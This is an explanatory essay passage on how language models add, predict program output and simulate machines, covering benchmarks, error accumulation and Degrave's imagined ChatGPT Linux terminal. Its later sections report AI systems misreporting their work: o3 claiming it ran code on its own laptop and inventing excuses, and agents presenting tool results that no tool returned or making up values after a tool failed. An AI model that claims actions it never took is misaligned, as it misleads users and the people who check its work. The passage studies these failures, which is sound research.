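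This matters for the Llama study, because Feucht and colleagues located the model's sums using the kind of search that *Parasite Features* criticises. But they also found the circles using only addition problems, then used them to change the model's answers about months and weekdays. A false variable fitted to one task would have no reason to work on another. The evidence for Haiku's last-digit path has a similar strength, since the researchers didn't choose its features to fit a theory of addition, and those features also control the year in a citation. There is good evidence that each model really uses the procedure described, though neither account is complete and larger or newer models may add differently.

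### "It only predicts the next word"

The first and longest stage of training rewards a language model only for predicting the next word, and a forward pass outputs only that prediction. People often use this to make the stronger claim that a model contains only statistics about which words follow which. Beckmann and Queloz describe this *deflationary* view as the simplest explanation of what language models do. On this view, a chatbot is a much larger version of a word-counting table such as the 4-gram model.

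Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, finds two claims in a well-known 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms combine in its training data. This could describe only the task, leaving open how the model does it. It could also mean that the model draws its answers from a huge memorised table, which is a claim about the algorithm and could be false.

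Haiku is evidence against that second claim, at least for sums. It uses a small table for combinations of digits and combines the result with an estimate of the sum's size. It uses the same method for sums that come up in citations and astronomical records. A table can only return what someone has put into it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman's own example is a small model that researchers trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. They removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data, and it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time when they tested it on positions from all possible games, including the removed ones.

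Some deflationists offer a better version of the table. They compare language models to systems that group similar inputs and retrieve an approximate answer, which would let the models handle inputs they have never seen. Yetman replies that to group inputs by shared features, the model needs some internal stand-in for those features, which is all he means by a representation. This seems right, but it also narrows the disagreement, because "approximate retrieval" is a reasonable description of how Haiku estimates that 36 + 59 is near 92. Beckmann and Queloz think that models use a range of mechanisms, from word-for-word memorisation to general principles, and that we have to ask which is at work in a given task.

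*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the argument as an attempt to show that language models have no minds. The argument succeeds only if "it only predicts the next word" competes with the explanation it is supposed to replace, and often it doesn't. Predicting the word after "2 + 2 =" is a small piece of arithmetic, so a model can predict and add at the same time. We can also explain a person's behaviour by describing their neurons, and few people conclude that the person has no beliefs. The paper adds that "next-word prediction" fits any output, so it doesn't tell us what a model will get right or wrong. The account of Haiku's two paths does tell us this, since it predicted what would happen to the citation.

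But an electronic calculator also implements an algorithm for addition, so finding one in a language model is not evidence that the model has a mind. Bender and colleagues mainly argued that a model trained only on text never takes part in sharing thoughts with a listener, so it has no communicative intent and readers supply the meaning themselves. The research on addition does not refute this. It shows only that learning from text can produce more than a record of which words go together, which weakens any argument based on the training objective alone.

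Grzankowski and colleagues think people can reasonably attribute knowledge or beliefs to a language model, provided that these words don't imply anything too demanding, but they treat consciousness differently. A model's training data is full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains in full why the model can produce similar descriptions. Unlike in the case of addition, this explanation competes with the claim that the model has experiences.

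## Predicting what a program will output without running it

A language model can add two small numbers in a single forward pass, but most programs chain many operations together, and each one depends on the results of earlier ones. To test whether a model can follow such a chain, researchers give it some code and an input, switch off its tools and ask what the program will print. Here is a small example:

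```
total = 0
for x in [3, 1, 4, 2]:
    if x > total:
        total = total + x
    else:
        total = total - x
print(total)
```

At a glance this looks like a program that adds up a list, which would print 10. An execution trace gives a different answer:

| Step | x | total before | Is x greater? | total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | yes | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | no | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | yes | 6 |
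| 4 | 2 | 6 | no | 4 |

The program prints 4. But in the list 1, 2, 4, 8, every number is greater than the total so far, so the program adds them all and prints 15. A model that guessed that the program adds up the whole list would get the second answer right but the first wrong. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model got it, so researchers test models with many programs, long runs and unfamiliar rules.

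### Results for 2026 models

The benchmark in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests. Each case has four questions. Two ask for the final output, one for an input that leads to a short run and the other for an input that leads to a long one. The other two ask for the values of several variables at a set point in the long run, either in the middle of a loop or just after it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its working before answering.

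| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables in mid-loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
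| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The benchmark doesn't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which came out later, so the top row is probably a little behind what is now possible.

Reasoning makes the biggest difference. Without it, every score fell by more than half, as we would expect from the theory of written intermediate steps. Longer inputs are also harder. In the Python cases, when given the same code with a shorter and a longer input, the four settings with high reasoning got only the shorter one right 339 times and only the longer one right 26 times. The questions about variables are harder still, partly because the model has to get several values right at once.

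The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and every other setting scored zero.

These scores don't show whether a model worked through every step. One contest program in the benchmark reads a string of 0s and 1s and adds a number to a running total for each character. The long input is "01" repeated 501 times. For the first eight characters, the program adds 0, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 6 and 2. Every second number is 2, and the others go up in twos from 0. Over the whole string, the 2s add up to 501 × 2 = 1,002 and the others to 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,000 = 250,500, which gives the correct output of 251,502. A model that spots this pattern after eight characters can skip the other 994. The benchmark's designers accept that a model might simulate each update, derive a formula like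 this one or recognise a familiar algorithm, and that accuracy doesn't show which it did.

Contest programs are also tidier than most software. Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, asked twelve models to predict whether a given test would pass or fail in 435 cases from real Python projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 73.5% of the failing tests, and when it predicted a failure it was right 98.7% of the time. The next best model found only about half of the failures, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found about a third. Most models predicted too often that a test would pass. They were also poor at predicting how long a test would take, usually overestimating it.

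Some programs' outputs can't be predicted from the code and input alone, because they also depend on the machine or on which version of a library it has. *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code*, by Lyu, Huang and colleagues, includes such programs among its 1,160 problems in eight areas. Other areas include buggy code, scientific calculations that require a lot of computing, and the checking of formal proofs. A wrong answer about a program that depends on its environment could mean that the model traced the code incorrectly or that it lacked information about the environment.

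All these tests require the model to have no tools, since a model with an interpreter can run the program. *Codoku* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving models programs with blanks, which can't run until the blanks are filled. The completed program has to return a specified value by following a specified path through the code. A toy example has 16,200 possible ways to fill the blanks, of which six work. Even with unrestricted use of tools, the best of five leading models solved only 54% of the large puzzles.

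### Random machines and long proofs

Researchers can reduce the risk that a model has memorised the test programs by generating new ones at random. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) generated 116 random Turing machines that stop after 8 to 128 steps. They gave each model the machine's rule table, the starting tape and a seven-part procedure for carrying out one step. After each step, software checked the tape the model had written. It prompted the model for the next step if the tape was correct and ended the run if it was not.

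Accuracy dropped quickly after about 20 steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did best, but its score was below 25% from step 60 onwards. The paper's introduction describes this as the model getting a transition right only about a quarter of the time. But the paper's formula defines the score as the share of runs, among those long enough to include a given step, that have had no errors up to that step. If a quarter of runs have no errors through step 60, the model is getting about 97.7% of individual steps right.

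Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each completed some of the 128-step runs. They can't have succeeded by a lucky guess, because the software checked every tape along the way, and they can't have memorised the machines, which didn't exist when their developers trained them. Each step was harder than Llama 4's lookups in the universality proof, because the model had to copy out the whole tape as well as find the right rule. Longer starting tapes lowered the scores, but less than longer runs did.

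*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) uses programs made of facts and rules in Prolog, a language for logic. A rule might say that *p* is true if *q* and *r* are true. The model has to decide whether a statement follows from the program, which means tracing it back through the rules until every branch ends in a fact. Half of the statements follow, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest of these problems in half a second.

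All the models did well on short chains of rules. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to a depth of 16 rules, but its accuracy fell to 67% at a depth of 20, and most of the others were close to guessing beyond a depth of 10. Deeper problems are also longer, and both depth and length reduced accuracy. When Al-Negheimish and colleagues kept the program's length fixed in a second test with four open models, average accuracy still fell from 85.5% for statements already listed as facts to about 68% at a depth of 10.

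As the problems got harder, several models increasingly answered that the statement didn't follow, which is right for half of the problems. At a depth of 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 statements, but only 34 of its explanations named the missing fact. Another 21 cited facts that the model could have proved, and the rest gave a vague argument or none. The exact split is uncertain because OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning, and another run of GPT-5.5 classified most of the explanations. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose full reasoning is public, named the missing fact in only 11% of its 91 correct rejections.

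So models reached many of these correct answers without tracing the program correctly. The bias towards predicting that software tests will pass may be similar. A model that can't follow a program to the end still has to answer, so it gives whichever answer seems more likely for that kind of question.

### How errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*:

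| Accuracy per step | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | Steps until the chance falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 6,931 |

The last column comes from solving *pⁿ* = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small errors ruin long runs, but small improvements also make much longer runs possible. Raising *p* from 0.999 to 0.9999 would barely show up in a test of single steps, yet it allows runs ten times as long.

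They tested the assumptions with a very simple task. The model gets a list of words with a number for each, and then a series of words whose numbers it must add to a running total. When they didn't write out their working, most models almost always got the first step right, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate can't explain this, so the rate must have risen along the way.

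To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse a model did at turn 100. Larger models had this problem too, although length alone affected them less. A plausible reason is that a language model continues text in the style of what came before, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

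This also fits a result from the random Turing machines. Lima and colleagues ran each machine twice, once sending the model the whole conversation at every step and once sending only the current tape. The models generally did better with the whole conversation. The software stopped each run at the first mistake, so the conversation contained only correct steps, which would have served as worked examples.

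With reasoning, the 2025 models could do far more steps of the running total in one reply. At an accuracy of at least 80%, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would need to get about 99.99% of steps right to do this. But a sum comes out the same in any order, so a model can split it into parts and add those up, which it couldn't do with the loop at the start of this section.

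The formula can also underestimate a model's accuracy. A model may go back and fix a mistake, or make one that doesn't matter because the program soon overwrites the variable. It may also skip steps, as with the string of 0s and 1s.

There is some evidence that skipping is common. Under the formula, doubling the number of steps squares the chance of a perfect run, which at least doubles the odds of an error. For example, a chance of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and the odds of an error rise from about 0.11 to 0.23. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* compares Python programs of different lengths within each type of question. Programs that took the computer twice as many steps had only about 5% higher odds of a wrong answer, and the data are compatible with no increase. Steps in one program can be harder than steps in another, which may hide part of the effect.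 Still, the gap between the predicted and observed increases is so large that the computer's step count looks like a poor measure of the model's work.

### Familiar programs with a twist

In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues, in a project with Google, tested whether language models could work out the results of programs, and found that the models did better if they wrote down the variables' values as they went. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024), La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues ran a much wider set of tests, usually three rounds of 30 programs each. The strongest models they tested, GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B, are far behind current ones, so the results are now of interest for the kinds of mistake the models made.

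| Test | What the model had to follow | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line programs | 10 to 50 lines of additions, subtractions and assignments | GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B fairly reliable; several others failed on short programs |
| Critical paths | 20 or 30 lines, only some of which affect the answer | GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B could benefit from the shorter path |
| Independent loops | up to nine loops, each with its own result | no decline for GPT-4 or LLaMA3-70B |
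| Redundant programs | several programs that should all give the same result | no help to GPT-4; much worse results for GPT-3.5 |
| Nested loops | loops inside loops | sharp drop beyond two levels |
| Sorting | eight sorting routines on 10 to 40 numbers | better results for well-known routines |

The sorting test shows most clearly that a model can give the right answer without following the code. Every correct sorting routine turns the same list into the same result, so the model can just put the numbers in order. GPT-3.5 seems to have done this for long lists, since it gave correct answers for lists of 40 numbers but wrote much less text than it did for shorter ones. La Malfa and colleagues call this "lazy execution".

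GPT-4 did something similar with nested loops, often guessing the final value correctly without going through the repetitions. The researchers used a prompt called Chain of Simulation, which instructs a model to simulate the program one instruction at a time and report the program's state as it goes. The prompt raised GPT-4's score on straight-line programs but lowered it on nested loops, because GPT-4's guesses were more accurate than its tracing.

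They also took five standard algorithms and changed each one slightly. For example, one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, and its altered version adds the even ones and subtracts the odd ones. Even with telling function names removed, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B were accurate on the standard versions, but they were much less accurate on the altered ones. The changes didn't make the programs longer or slower to run, so a model that traced the code should have done about equally well on both versions. Asking for a step-by-step simulation nearly always improved accuracy on the altered versions, but only slightly.

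A more recent study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), changes the language rather than the program. The prompt contains complete formal rules for a small language similar to C. The model has to say whether a program will run successfully or stop with an error such as division by zero, and which rule the error breaks. One condition swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" means subtract. Another replaces the usual symbols with new ones, so that a star means add. Accuracy fell sharply in both conditions, and also fell as programs got longer.

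Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on habits from training instead of applying the rules they are given. This is a fair explanation of the errors with swapped symbols, though people would also make mistakes if "+" suddenly meant subtract. The drop in performance with new symbols is more informative, because a star has no existing meaning in arithmetic that could interfere as much. It suggests that models use familiar symbols to recognise what a program is for. But the study covered only open models, and neither it nor La Malfa and colleagues' work shows how the strongest current models handle such changes.

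Familiar benchmarks can cause the same problem as familiar algorithms. In a later study, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) gave a version of GPT-3.5 the first part of questions from a published test about tracking objects. The model completed them almost word for word, including the answers.

### Training on execution traces

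Ordinary training data contains few execution traces, so several groups have made their own. In *Making LLMs Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought*, Eguchi and Akiba built a Python interpreter that writes a detailed trace as it runs. Their method, ET-CoT, trains a language model on many of these traces so that it writes a trace before answering. The trained model did better than others of similar size on standard tests of output prediction.

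*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training data written in ordinary English. A language model turns the real trace into an explanation of what happens at each line, with the specific values. The model's instructions warn that the code may contain bugs and may not do what its names suggest, to counter the same habit that the altered algorithms exposed. Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, break the procedure down further by training a small model first on the separate parts of long multiplication, such as multiplying two digits or adding a carry, and then on complete worked examples.

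In 2025 Meta released the Code World Model, whose training included traces of Python programs. The October benchmark paper quotes a comparison from Meta's work on a smaller model with 8 billion weights. Adding traces to that model's training raised its score on CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score for fixing bugs in real software hardly changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. So a model can get much better at predicting what code does without getting better at repairing it.

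The skill may not extend very far either. In Bogomolov and Zharov's test on real projects, the Code World Model found only 21% of the failing tests. When they asked how long a test would take, it gave "0 ms" in 247 cases, with the explanation that it couldn't calculate the time precisely. It had been trained on line-by-line traces of Python programs, which don't record running time. The transformer trained on MicroPy did handle unfamiliar programs, but in a far simpler language.

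### Slips and guesses

Execution doesn't require perfect reliability. Someone who traces a long program with pencil and paper will sooner or later misread a line or drop a minus sign, but we would still say they were executing the program by hand, just not very well. Even computer chips make an occasional error. Whether a process counts as execution depends on whether each state comes from the one before it in the way the program specifies, and this can be true of nearly all the steps in a run that ends with the wrong answer.

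Wrong answers are useful because different methods produce different errors. In the four-step loop, suppose someone forgets to subtract at step 2 and leaves the total at 3. If they do everything else correctly, their total goes to 7 and then 5. We would expect an answer of 5 from execution with one slip and an answer of 10 from a guess that the program adds up the list.

Researchers have found both kinds of error. La Malfa and colleagues paired stories about people exchanging goods with equivalent programs. In the stories, GPT-4o sometimes subtracted items from one person without adding them to the other, or combined two purchases into one. In the programs, models sometimes kept using a variable's old value after the code had set it to zero. These are slips in a process that otherwise follows the instructions. GPT-5.5 was closer to guessing when it rejected the proofs for the wrong reasons,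 as was GPT-3.5 when it produced sorted lists without sorting steps. The October benchmark doesn't classify its wrong answers in this way, so we don't know how many of the strongest model's errors were slips.

The same model can follow a program for a while and then fall back on what usually happens, all in a single reply. Models have correctly run random machines for 128 steps, which "pattern matching" doesn't explain, but they do worse on slightly altered algorithms, which "execution" doesn't explain either. Some shortcuts also show understanding. Replacing 1,002 repetitions with a formula takes a better grasp of the program than working through them, even though it isn't step-by-step execution of the code as written. Some compilers make the same kind of replacement to speed programs up.

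The comparison with a chip also has a practical limit. At 99.99% accuracy per step, a person or a model has an even chance of completing about 7,000 steps without a mistake, which is enough for many small programs. A chip carries out billions of instructions per second, so at the same error rate it would probably make its first mistake within a few microseconds, and almost no existing software would work on it.

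## A pretended Linux terminal and a false claim to have run code

In two well-known cases, a model without an interpreter wrote as if it had one. In December 2022, Jonas Degrave, a machine learning researcher, asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a computer, and it did so convincingly. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a new OpenAI model often said it had run code, sometimes on a laptop of its own, even though nobody had asked it to pretend.

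### Degrave's terminal

A Linux terminal is a window where people type commands to control a computer that runs the Linux operating system. Degrave told ChatGPT to act as one and to reply only with what the terminal should show, without explanations. Then he started typing commands.

Hackaday's *A VM in an AI* (2022) retells the early steps. (A VM, or virtual machine, is a computer imitated in software.) ChatGPT produced a list of directories. Degrave had it create a file of jokes, and when he displayed the file later, the same jokes appeared. He gave it a line of Python that computes 6 × 5 + 3, and it replied 33. It also gave the right output for a program that finds the first ten primes, and the expected greeting from a program packaged with Docker, a tool for running software in isolation.

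The terminal's output showed no graphics chip but a working internet connection. Degrave asked it for the latest version of PyTorch and got 1.12.1. He then visited ChatGPT's web address from inside the terminal, found a chatbot called Assistant, and sent it a question. It replied with a good explanation of artificial intelligence. Willison (2022), a software developer who shared the experiment on 5 December, called such replies hallucinated, the usual word for things a language model makes up and presents as fact. Finally, Degrave got the imaginary Assistant to act as a Linux terminal too.

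Some readers thought a real Linux machine must be involved. There wasn't one, because ChatGPT had no tools at the time. The speed of one reply also suggests that ChatGPT didn't carry out the program's steps. The prime number program was short but very inefficient, and took about 30 seconds on Degrave's computer. ChatGPT answered in about 10 seconds, and Degrave joked that the virtual machine was already faster than his laptop. ChatGPT takes roughly the same time to write each token, however much work the program involves, and this answer was only ten small numbers. The numbers are also one of the most familiar lists in mathematics, so ChatGPT could have written them from memory.

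### Simulated fires and simulated sums

John Searle, who later claimed that a wall could implement WordStar, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything. He pointed out that nobody expects a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave us wet.

One common reply is that simulating a sum, unlike simulating a fire, produces the real thing. *Searle's Chinese Room*, a short web essay, points out that simulated addition is real addition, unlike a simulated car, because adding is something we do with information. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson gave Searle a similar reply, which musicale quotes on Hacker News. He argued that if a program acts just as though it were multiplying, most people would accept that it really is.

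David Chalmers turned this idea into a general rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains. A simulation of something is also a real instance of it if being that thing depends only on how the system's parts are organised. Addition plausibly meets this condition, while heat and wetness don't.

Searle could accept much of this, because his complaint is about meaning. He says that a computer that answers "2 plus 2" with "4" has no idea that "4" means 4. He grants that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities but no intentionality", the property of being about something. The philosopher Fred Dretske was stricter, and thought that adding machines don't literally add, but that people add by using them. Whichever of them is right, the 33 differs from a simulated fire, which nobody can cook on, because Degrave could have used it in a calculation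 of his own.

The word "simulation" also covers two different activities. A weather program goes through a series of states that correspond to successive states of the atmosphere. An actor playing a pianist in a film only has to look as if he is playing. Chalmers's rule applies to the first kind of simulation. A system that goes through the steps of a calculation is calculating, even if we call it a simulation. If it only writes down what the result would look like, it hasn't carried out that calculation, though the result may still be correct.

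We can therefore ask whether the output in each of the terminal's replies is useful outside the pretence, and whether the event the reply implied took place.

| The terminal displayed | What was real | What was not |
|---|---|---|
| 33, from the line of Python | the correct answer | the Python interpreter |
| The first ten primes | a correct list | the program's 30-second search |
| A file of jokes, shown again later | the jokes, stored in the conversation | a file that other software could open |
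| A list of directories | a list of names | the directories |
| A working internet connection | only the text | any contact with another computer |
| An explanation from "Assistant" | the explanation | the server that supposedly sent it |

The answer 33 is harder to classify than the table suggests. The arithmetic is easy enough that ChatGPT could have multiplied 6 by 5 and then added 3, as the program specifies, in which case it did calculate the answer, but without Python. It could also have reached 33 some other way, and we can't tell which from the correct answer alone.

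The file of jokes is also a mixed case. The jokes really were stored in the text of the conversation, which ChatGPT received again with each command. Percepta's network stores a program's variables in the same way. But no other program could have opened the file, and it would have disappeared with the conversation.

The last row shows how one reply can be both genuine and fictional. ChatGPT never sent a question to a chatbot on another computer, but it can explain artificial intelligence well, and a reader could learn as much from the imaginary Assistant's explanation as from one ChatGPT gave as itself.

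### Simulators and the characters they produce

The pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022 that language models are best thought of as *simulators*. On this account, the model is like the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but have no preference about the outcome. The prompt sets up a situation, and each new token moves it forward by one step. The characters and objects that appear in the text are *simulacra*. A model can write the lines of both the detective and the murderer in a story, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is the model.

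Milička's (2024) *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* builds on this theory to distinguish three meanings of "ChatGPT": the character that users talk to, everything that this character runs on (the model, its settings and the web interface), and the underlying model alone. Degrave replaced the usual character with an imaginary machine, but the model stayed the same.

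Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a simpler version, in which a chatbot plays a part. They prefer to compare it to an improviser than to a scripted actor, because it doesn't settle every detail of its character in advance. Their example is the game of 20 Questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot that claims to be thinking of an object may not have chosen one, and may only be giving answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits those answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

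The same was probably true of Degrave's directories. No record of them existed until he asked for the list, and he might have got different ones if he had regenerated the reply. But once the names were in the conversation, later replies could stay consistent with them, which made the machine seem real.

### Whether prediction requires simulation

There is little reason to think that language models generally predict text by reconstructing the process that produced it, although the word "simulator" can suggest this, since a weather simulator works through the processes that produce the weather. Suppose a web page contains the line "3,599 = 59 × 61". The author probably chose 59 and 61 and multiplied them. A model that has read only "3,599 =" would have to find those factors before it could repeat the multiplication, and finding them is harder than multiplying them. The research on addition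 is further evidence, because Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from text by people who had mostly been taught to carry, but it adds by a different method.

Defenders of the theory reply that it describes how the text develops over time, not what happens inside the model. On their account, the model supplies the rule for each step, by whatever means. Milička makes the somewhat bolder claim that an ideal predictor would simulate everything behind a text, including its author's mind, and that present models already simulate many of these processes.

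Critics object that the weaker version hardly predicts anything, since any system that repeatedly adds to its own output would count as a simulator. But it does capture an important feature of language models, which is how much their behaviour depends on the text they are given. If you give a strong chess engine the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, it looks for the best next move, not the one Carlsen would play. A language model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it, whether that is a conversation, a recipe or a terminal session.

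So it is fair to say that ChatGPT simulated a Linux terminal, in the sense that its text developed much as a terminal's would, but that doesn't mean anything inside ChatGPT worked like a Linux machine.

### o3's laptop

Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a *reasoning model* whose written working is usually hidden from the user. The model had no tools in these tests. Human testers and AI investigators produced more than 1,000 conversations with it, and Transluce then used its own software to search them for surprising behaviour.

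In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed it could run code on a laptop of its own. TechSpot reports that o3 described running code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copying the results into its answer. Transluce also counted 352 instances of o3 inventing detailed justifications involving code it had supposedly run.

In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. o3 gave a long number and claimed to have tested it with software, but it had run nothing. The number was divisible by 3, which anyone can check by adding up its digits. When the user challenged o3, it said it had copied the number incorrectly and could no longer recover the real prime because it had closed the interpreter.

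Transluce suggested several possible causes:

- Language models sometimes make things up, whatever the subject.
- Training that rewards correct final answers may give a model no reason to admit that it can't solve a problem or is guessing.
- A model that used a code tool during training may continue to write as if it had one.
- The software discarded o3's hidden working after each reply. When a user asked how it had found an answer, the model could no longer consult that working, so it had to produce a plausible story.

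The last of these puts o3 in much the same position as the chatbot playing 20 Questions. Shanahan and colleagues point out that such a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. o3 had a hidden monologue, but lost it between replies. That loss might explain why o3 invented an account of its method when asked later. It doesn't explain why o3 would claim to have run code in the same reply as the answer, when the monologue was still available.

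Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a person might say something false: they believe it, they want to deceive, or they tend to make things up without meaning any harm. They argue that only the third applies literally to a chatbot, so it cannot literally lie, though it can play characters who are mistaken or deceitful. For example, a model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup might name France, who won in 2018, as the current champions. It would then be playing someone who was well informed in 2018. o3 might similarly have been playing a helpful programmer. Claiming to have used a laptop fits that role, because people who answer technical questions online often mention running code on their own computers.

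But Shanahan and colleagues were mainly writing about models that hadn't yet been trained further by trial and reward, and o3 had a great deal of that training. Transluce found that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also made such false claims, and that the reasoning models made them more often than OpenAI's GPT models did. The GPT models learned from programmers' writing too, so if imitation of programmers were the whole explanation, we would expect them to make these claims about as often. The later training therefore probably contributed. Claiming to have checked an answer makes it more persuasive, so training that rewards persuasive answers could encourage such claims, though Transluce's results don't show whether this happened.

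OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. The version of o3 that OpenAI released could run Python in ChatGPT, so its claim to have run code there could be true, though a claim to have run it on a MacBook couldn't. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* acknowledged that models can hallucinate or be dishonest, and described an early method for training them to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut.

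### Invented results from real tools

Models with tools can also report results that no tool returned. A model gets its tools from a *scaffold*, the software that supplies its prompts and acts on its output, and the two together are called an agent. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 agents on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs in which an agent reported tool results without having run any tool ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current ones may be quite different.

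Gurram traces much of the problem to the scaffold. After a model writes a request for a tool, the scaffold should stop the model, run the tool and add the result to the text. This scaffold had no rule for stopping the model, so some models wrote a request and then went on to write a final answer. The scaffold gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without running the tool. Like ChatGPT when it acted as a terminal, these models continued the text past the point where a real machine should have taken over. If the scaffold had stopped them after the request, the same models could have received real results.

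These invented results also fooled people. Three annotators labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect, and agreed unanimously on 91. However, they had been given only descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they couldn't tell whether the temperature in an answer came from the tool. Gurram wrote software that worked out what the tools should have returned. It could check 85 of the runs, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority label on 18. The recomputed results supported the software's verdict in 16 of these and the annotators' label in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

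The scoring method can completely change how well a model appears to perform. On the same 306 runs by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a crude comparison of words in the answer with words in the task description gave a score of 63.4%, while Gurram's software gave 5.6%.

*Fabrication* can also happen after a tool has run. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), the model successfully calls a tool to look up an exact value, but the experimenters replace the result with something unusable. The model can then report the problem honestly, give a misleading refusal, hedge, or make up a value. The study compared instructions for preventing made-up values and found that an instruction works if it names something the model may do instead of answering. Removing the instruction to rely on the tool was not enough. This fits the role-play account, because a helpful assistant that has no acceptable way to report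 a failure is likely to answer anyway.

*StateMirror* (2026) gives a higher figure for a different fault. It found "hallucinated" tool calls in 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent runs (32.3% of those that solved the problem and 46.6% of those that failed). A tool call is text in an agreed format that the scaffold treats as an instruction to run something. A hallucinated call rests on a wrong assumption about the machine, for instance that a certain file exists. An agent can make such a call and report the resulting error truthfully, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents claim to have run something they didn't.

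### What a transcript can't show

If a chat shows a line of Python followed by 33, we can't tell from the text whether an interpreter or the model produced the number. Many current chatbots can run code, so one could run several of Degrave's commands and show the same output ChatGPT invented in 2022.

Some outputs are harder to invent than others. Near a large number *N*, about one whole number in ln *N* is prime, which is about one in 355 for 512-bit numbers (about 155 digits). Someone who remembers that such a prime must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would still guess correctly only about once in 142 tries. Asking for a large prime is therefore a fairly good test of whether a model has run code, and ordinary software can check the answer in a moment. Asking for the next prime after a number the user chooses is safer, because a model might have memorised a famous large prime.

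A correct answer to such a test is good evidence of a computation, but it doesn't show where the computation took place, since the model might have done the arithmetic in its written working. Recent facts in a model's output can also wrongly suggest that it has internet access. PyTorch 1.12.1, the version shown in Degrave's terminal, came out in August 2022, whereas ChatGPT's training data supposedly ended in September 2021. ChatGPT had no internet connection, but some newer text may have got into its training data, or it may have guessed correctly by continuing the series of version numbers.

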